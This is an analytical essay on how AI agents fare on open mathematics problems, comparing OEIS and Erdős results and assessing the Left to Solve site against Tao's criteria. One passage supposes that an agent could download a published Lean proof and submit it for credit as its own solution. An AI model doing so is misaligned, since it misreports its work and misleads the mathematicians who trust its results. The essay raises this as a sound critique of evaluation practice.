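A set of n numbers has 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty one. Their sums must all be different, and none can exceed n times the largest member, so the largest member must be at least about 2ⁿ/n. Erdős conjectured that it must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The question dates from 1931, and the best earlier construction had a largest member of about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, a large enough set can have a largest member below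 that fraction of 2ⁿ. The solution found in the main run cost $405, over the $300 limit, so it did not count towards the score.

All the attempts together, including these extra ones, cost more than $220,000 and solved five problems. The researchers tried 56 of the other problems two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts, and solved none of them.

By 29 October, Epoch AI had recorded solutions to 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of the list, and many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release. That total includes anyone's solutions, at any cost, so it isn't comparable with the 3 percent from a single attempt at a fixed price. But it does make Epoch AI's 1 September verdict that AI breakthroughs were "real but still fairly uncommon" look dated after two months.

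### Why the same models did so differently

Three models took both the OEIS test and the Erdős test:

| Model | OEIS conjectures settled | Bloom's Erdős problems settled, at $300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26% of 492, at $50 | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% of 100, at $200 | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% of 100, at $200 | 0 of 68 |

All three had more money per problem on the Erdős test and still solved nothing. The gap must come mainly from the problems.

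The way the problems were selected explains much of this. The 492 conjectures came from a pool of 2,649, from which Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini choose problems that were interesting but not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. Nearly half of the OEIS conjectures concern sequences whose entries list no links or references, and one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 percent of the conjectures. Someone who publishes that many conjectures can't study each one for long, and other people probably haven't studied most of them either. Bloom chose his problems for difficulty and interest. Most of them had already attracted a lot of attention, and specialists had already tried the obvious approaches.

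Lean adds to the difference. An OEIS conjecture usually involves whole numbers and simple operations on them, which Mathlib covers well. A proof of a major Erdős problem may depend on a deep theorem that Mathlib lacks, and the agent then has to prove that theorem too. Epoch AI gives the unit distance problem as an extreme example. An OpenAI model's solution was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A model may therefore have had a correct idea for one of Bloom's problems and run out of money while writing it in Lean. Left to Solve accepts only Lean proofs, so it has the same bias towards problems with short, elementary solutions.

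Even a very high score on solved problems is a poor predictor of how a model will do on open ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard problems that mathematicians have already solved. A pre-release version of the model scored 3 percent on Bloom's list. Part of this gap comes from having to write a complete Lean proof.

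The costs differ even more than the scores. Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each OEIS conjecture it settled. If its failed attempts each used the full $50, as was typical, the whole run cost about $18,700, or nearly $130 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost per solution on their list at about $10,000, roughly 80 times as much.

With thousands of OEIS conjectures to try, agents on Left to Solve could therefore solve many open problems without solving any of the kind Bloom chose. Most of the 3,093 solved open problems that 林 reports are probably easier ones. The site's leading contributors use newer models than those in the OEIS test, so they may well do better than 30 percent. But none of the press reports mentions an open problem solved there that specialists had seriously tried to solve.

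### Testing Left to Solve against Tao's criteria

林 also quotes praise from Terence Tao for what AI has done with open problems, but doesn't say which results Tao meant. Tao was more cautious in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, where he said that most evidence of this kind had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom summarise four shortcomings he identified and add one of their own.

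Left to Solve does better than most AI companies at reporting failures because it has the Graveyard. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* notes that a fixed problem set adds a "denominator" to a list of successes, and Baud's records supply a rough one. But an agent that gives up after ten minutes counts the same as one that works for three days, and contributors choose which problems to try. Someone could also finish a proof privately before reserving the problem. The launch-day rate of about one accepted proof for every three problems taken is therefore hard to interpret.

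The second shortcoming is that the front page of Left to Solve gives no cost for any proof. At the OEIS test's price of about $130 per solution, the 3,093 open problems would have cost roughly $400,000 at list prices. Contributors with monthly subscriptions probably paid much less. If agents reported how much computing each proof took, Baud could also send the proofs that took suspiciously little to a human reviewer first.

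Tao's third concern is that mathematicians may have guided the AI. Adamczewski and Bloom ruled this out by giving every model the same published set-up and no help during the attempt. On Left to Solve, the agent runs on its owner's computer, where the owner can suggest a lemma or correct a bad plan, and the public credit would look the same. Most owners probably only paste in the line from the front page. Even then, the agent's brief contains "everything known" about the problem, which may include useful ideas from people who worked on it before. Providing this information is a sensible way to get problems solved, but it makes the agent's own contribution harder to judge.

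The remaining item on Tao's list, overlap with existing literature, is the most serious for Left to Solve. In the controlled tests, the agents had no internet access. For Bloom's list, the models' training data also ended before anyone had published a solution. Adamczewski gave some agents an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, which did not improve their results on the OEIS sample. This suggests that few of the answers were in older papers, although the models may already have learned some of those papers in training.

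An agent on Left to Solve has to use the internet to submit its proof, so it may also be able to search for a solution. For some problems, it could find one already written in Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues released their 492 OEIS statements through *Formal Conjectures*, the library from which Baud seems to have copied most of his problem statements. Adamczewski has since published the Lean proofs from his tests, which settled 160 of the 492. Unless the library's maintainers or Baud had already marked these conjectures as solved, an agent could download a proof, submit it and get credit for solving an open problem. The same applies to the Lean proofs that OpenAI released in October.

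Adamczewski and Bloom add to the list that nobody compares different models on the same problems. Left to Solve doesn't do this either. Its records might include enough problems attempted by several models to allow a limited comparison, but the budgets and amount of human help would still differ.

Baud could fix much of this with a small test of his own. He could draw 100 open entries at random, give each model one attempt per entry with a limit of $50 per attempt, and publish every result. This would cost at most $5,000 per model. If the models succeeded about as often as in the OEIS test, mathematicians would have only about 30 solutions per model to compare with the original problems and the literature.

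## What mathematicians gain from thousands of checked proofs

When Lean accepts a proof of a faithful statement, mathematicians know that the statement is true. They usually also want to know why. Take the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. It has a short proof in Lean:

```lean
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
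  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The proof checks the case n = 0 and then shows that if the formula holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. A picture proves the same thing. A square of n² dots grows into the next larger square when n dots are added along one side, n along an adjacent side and one in the corner. That adds 2n + 1 dots, the next odd number. The picture also suggests a new theorem. Enlarging a cube of side n in the same way takes 3n² + 3n + 1 small cubes, so 1 + 7 + 19 + … should always give a cube, and it does (1 + 7 = 8, and 8 + 19 = 27). The Lean proof also contains the step from n² to (n + 1)², but `ring`, an automatic procedure for algebra, hides it.

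A reader can still find the idea in a five-line proof, but Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* predicted on the day of its release that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anybody fully understood it. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He expects others to simplify it greatly, perhaps very soon.

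An unexplained proof can still be very useful if other results depend on it. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers, but he had to assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis, the stronger statement that Alpöge proved, to prove that the test never fails. People can now rely on the test without reading any of the 17 million lines.

A counterexample can also be useful without an explanation. Euler conjectured that four fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. This disproved the conjecture, so mathematicians could stop trying to prove it.

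Few entries on Left to Solve matter to other results the way the Riemann hypothesis does. Hardly anything depends on whether a typical OEIS conjecture is true, so most of the benefit of proving one would have to come from the ideas in the proof.

### The 1979 essay

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs", arguing against computer scientists who hoped to make software reliable by proving programs correct in formal logic. The three saw a proof as a message from one person to others. They thought mathematicians come to believe a theorem gradually, as colleagues read the proof, look for mistakes, retell it more simply and use it in their own work. A mistake is less likely to survive all of this than a single reading. They argued that formal proofs about programs were so long and dull that nobody would retell them,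 so these proofs would not go through the process that makes mathematics reliable.

Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is an example of this process. It states that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces is always 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But Euler had no exact definition of the solids he meant. A picture frame made of four bars with slanted joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 4. Mathematicians argued about such cases for another hundred years before they had a definition that excluded them.

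### The Industrialization of Noise

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) retell Euler's story as part of an attack on the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. They first argue that a model can now write a proof for almost nothing, but a person needs as much time as ever to read one. They conclude that anyone who publishes proofs in bulk uses up the attention mathematicians need to find the good ones.

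One could reply that Lean has already checked many of the proofs, but DeMillo and Lipton object on three grounds, which they call specification, regress and utility.

**Specification** is the worry that the formal statement may not match the intended question. Erdős Problem 123 shows that the worry is justified. But Euler's story also supports formalisation, since anyone who states his formula in Lean has to define a polyhedron first. One aim of *Formal Conjectures* is to clarify what conjectures mean. An agent can take part in the process the 1979 essay describes, as when one agent's solution to Problem 741 exposed the ambiguity in the word "density".

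**Regress** is the problem of who checks the checker. A mathematician who relies on Lean also relies on its kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath. DeMillo and Lipton report that Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture in 2026, and that an independent checker, Nanoda, also missed the error. (The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1.) They fear that a false theorem could slip into a shared library and ruin everything built on it. The danger is serious because anyone with a Lean proof of 0 = 1 could prove Goldbach's conjecture in one more line and refute it in another.

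They overstate the problem, though. They list the language model among the things a reader has to trust, but Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. Human referees make mistakes too, and nobody can rerun their checks, whereas a computer can recheck every old proof after Lean's developers fix a bug. A bug would also do limited damage on Left to Solve because most entries don't depend on one another. DeMillo and Lipton predict that formal provers "will always report FAILED" for truly interesting theorems, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed several checkers in the month their paper appeared.

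The objection that matters most for Left to Solve is about utility. Suppose the statement is right and Lean has no bugs. DeMillo and Lipton argue that an unreadable proof still conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified. Mathematicians value a proof mainly because they can use its techniques elsewhere.

They go too far in treating machine-made proofs in general as dead ends. After OpenAI's model solved Erdős's unit distance problem in May, mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), and related techniques solved other important problems within days. But those mathematicians had a short written proof to read. They could hardly have worked so fast from the enormous Lean version, and Left to Solve requires agents to submit only a Lean proof.

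DeMillo and Lipton end by challenging any developer with an important result to submit an abstract to an American Mathematical Society meeting, where nearly every reasonable abstract is accepted, and to send somebody who can explain the proof and answer questions. Many of Baud's contributors, who may know little mathematics, would struggle with this. Ten-minute talks on all 3,093 reported solutions to open problems would take more than 500 hours, but DeMillo and Lipton ask for only one interesting result, and choosing it would already be useful work.

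### The case for formal proof

Language models can write wrong proofs that look convincing. Tsoukalas and colleagues see formal proof as a remedy, because Lean rejects faulty arguments before an expert has to read them. They are now using their agent for research in five fields, including algebraic geometry and quantum optics. A researcher in the middle of a project can benefit from a quick answer to a small question even if the proof is ugly, because they already know why they need the answer.

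Readers can't always tell whether a proof is correct. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) discusses Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three numbers with a + b = c. Other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand the proof, and Cohn argues that it has therefore had little impact, even if it is valid. A Lean version could settle whether the proof is correct, but somebody would still have to explain the ideas.

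Formal proof also helps people without a reputation. A professor who receives a stranger's proof of a famous conjecture will probably not read it, which is sensible because nearly all such proofs are wrong. If the proof has passed Lean's checks, the professor has a much better reason to look at it.

Agents can also build on one another's theorems, as they do on Prove2Me. Its developers, Chen and colleagues, contrast the speed of agents with that of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which volunteers took about eighteen months to put a theorem by the Fields Medallist Peter Scholze into Lean. Scholze had asked for the check because he had some doubts about his proof, and the volunteers found a simplification while working on it. People who hand the whole job to agents are less likely to make such discoveries, because they never have to work through the proof themselves.

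### Papers and letters

Baud has at least recognised that Lean files are not enough. The menu of Left to Solve has a page of "Solutions written up for human readers", and another on how these papers are "Checked, reviewed and corrected". It is unclear from the menu whether the reviewers are people or language models. Their work is important either way, because Lean checks only the code and would not detect a written version that left out a step or described a different argument.

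The report that Colin Snyder's project published with its Lean proof of Erdős Problem 123 shows how much a good paper could add. The problem is about writing large numbers as sums of products of powers of three given numbers, where no summand divides another. Suppose the three numbers are 3, 5 and 7. The usual method subtracts from a large number n a correction, made from powers of 5 and 7, that has the same remainder as n when divided by 3. The result is a multiple of 3, so one can divide it by 3 and repeat the process with the smaller number.

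The method needs a stock of numbers for which suitable sums are already known, covering every whole number from some N up to a fixed multiple of N. It can't create this stock itself. A computer can build the stock for particular triples, but the problem is about all triples. According to Snyder's report, this is why several attractive ideas had failed. A mathematician who reads this knows which part of the Lean proof to study and can look for a better way to build the stock. An accompanying report can thus supply the "motivated narrative" that DeMillo and Lipton rightly say Lean code lacks.

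Good papers take work, which Baud's incentives do little to encourage. He promises fame to the first solver, and his leaderboard displays Lean proofs. Mathematicians also honour later proofs that explain more or use simpler tools. DeMillo and Lipton cite Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg, who found an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after the first proof. Cohn admits that his profession gives too little credit for polishing other people's discoveries, though he expects this to change. Baud could set an example by awarding points for clear explanations of proofs already on the site.

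Cohn also says that the keeper of a problem list invites people to solve the problems and expects those who do to help others understand the solution and, if possible, pose new problems. He spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and her solution won her a Fields Medal. He still counts her success as a gain for himself, because it opened up work he could contribute to. A Lean file alone rarely helps other mathematicians in these ways.

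Baud's page of letters to "the authors we build on" suggests that he feels some obligation to them. Writing to them can help both sides. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* reports that after Adamczewski wrote to the OEIS editors, one of them, Sean Irvine, pointed him to the mailing list where readers caught the two faulty disproofs.

### What mathematicians say about bulk solving

Most public criticism targets AI companies. Twenty-five Fields Medallists signed a declaration in September, which Tao (2026) published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that the companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms both mathematics and mathematicians. According to Agence Science-Presse's *IA* (2026), Peter Woit, a physicist in Columbia University's mathematics department, called OpenAI's October release a "slopocalypse" even if every proof was correct,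 because experts would need months to check them all.

Terence Tao worries more about how AI solutions affect the problems themselves. On 3 September Tao (2026) warned on the social network Mastodon that an AI solution could "contaminate" a problem as a source of further advances. His example was the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI's model tackled later that month. Weather forecasters don't need the answer, so the value would lie largely in what mathematicians learn while looking for it. A week later Tao described the loss as "lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed, and new targets located".

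Tao argued in another post that promising problems are now the scarce resource. Even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, so mathematicians may stop sharing their ideas. Left to Solve could add to this pressure, because it takes conjectures from preprints and offers them to hundreds of agents. But its record of failed attempts may help with another of Tao's complaints, that nobody can tell which problems are still beyond AI.

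Lausson (2026) reported in *Pour le salut de la discipline* that Tao has proposed declaring some categories of problems off limits to AI, to protect the "ecosystem" in which future mathematicians train. A first research problem teaches students something that exercises with known answers don't, because they don't know whether the claim is true or whether the usual methods will work. Many OEIS conjectures and special cases of Erdős problems would suit a beginner, and agents are solving these fastest.

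The damage may also go beyond the problems that agents solve. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, quotes a student who used to be very motivated but now doesn't "feel like putting in any effort at all". Keeping a few problems in reserve would probably not restore that motivation.

A general ban would be hard to enforce, since one person with an agent could break it. Baud could easily respect a voluntary ban, for example by letting anyone who poses a problem keep it off his list for a few years. Agents could still find the problem elsewhere, but his site would no longer invite them to work on it or brief them on it.

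Other mathematicians object to the idea that their work consists of solving listed problems. Lauren Williams of Harvard told The Washington Post that people wrongly imagine a box of conjectures from which mathematicians pull one and try to prove it. Left to Solve closely resembles that box. For Peyré, the rewarding part is discovering in conversation that one idea might explain two distant problems, then building a concept that others can use. He studies how cells develop, where the difficulty is often finding a mathematical question whose answer would reveal something about the cells. He found only one result related to his research among OpenAI's 700 manuscripts. He thinks AI still has a lot to learn about asking good questions. Left to Solve doesn't help with that, because it starts from questions that are already formulated.

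AI can still help someone who has a question of their own. 林 reports that Tao has said it lets him try bolder ideas in his research. This differs from solving a list of problems because Tao can judge what the answer means and what to ask next.

DeMillo seems to be the only academic who commented publicly on Left to Solve itself in its first days. On Number 10 he called it further evidence for "the industrialization of noise". He had announced the paper of that name the day before the site opened, so he can't have formed his opinion from the site's proofs. Two days before that, he had published a post titled "The Riemann Hypothesis Drop is Invalid", although the Lean and Mathlib communities had already confirmed the proof. Thomas Bloom and the OEIS editors do not appear to have commented on the site. Their opinions would be more informative, because they know the problems and could point to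 a solution they had learned from.
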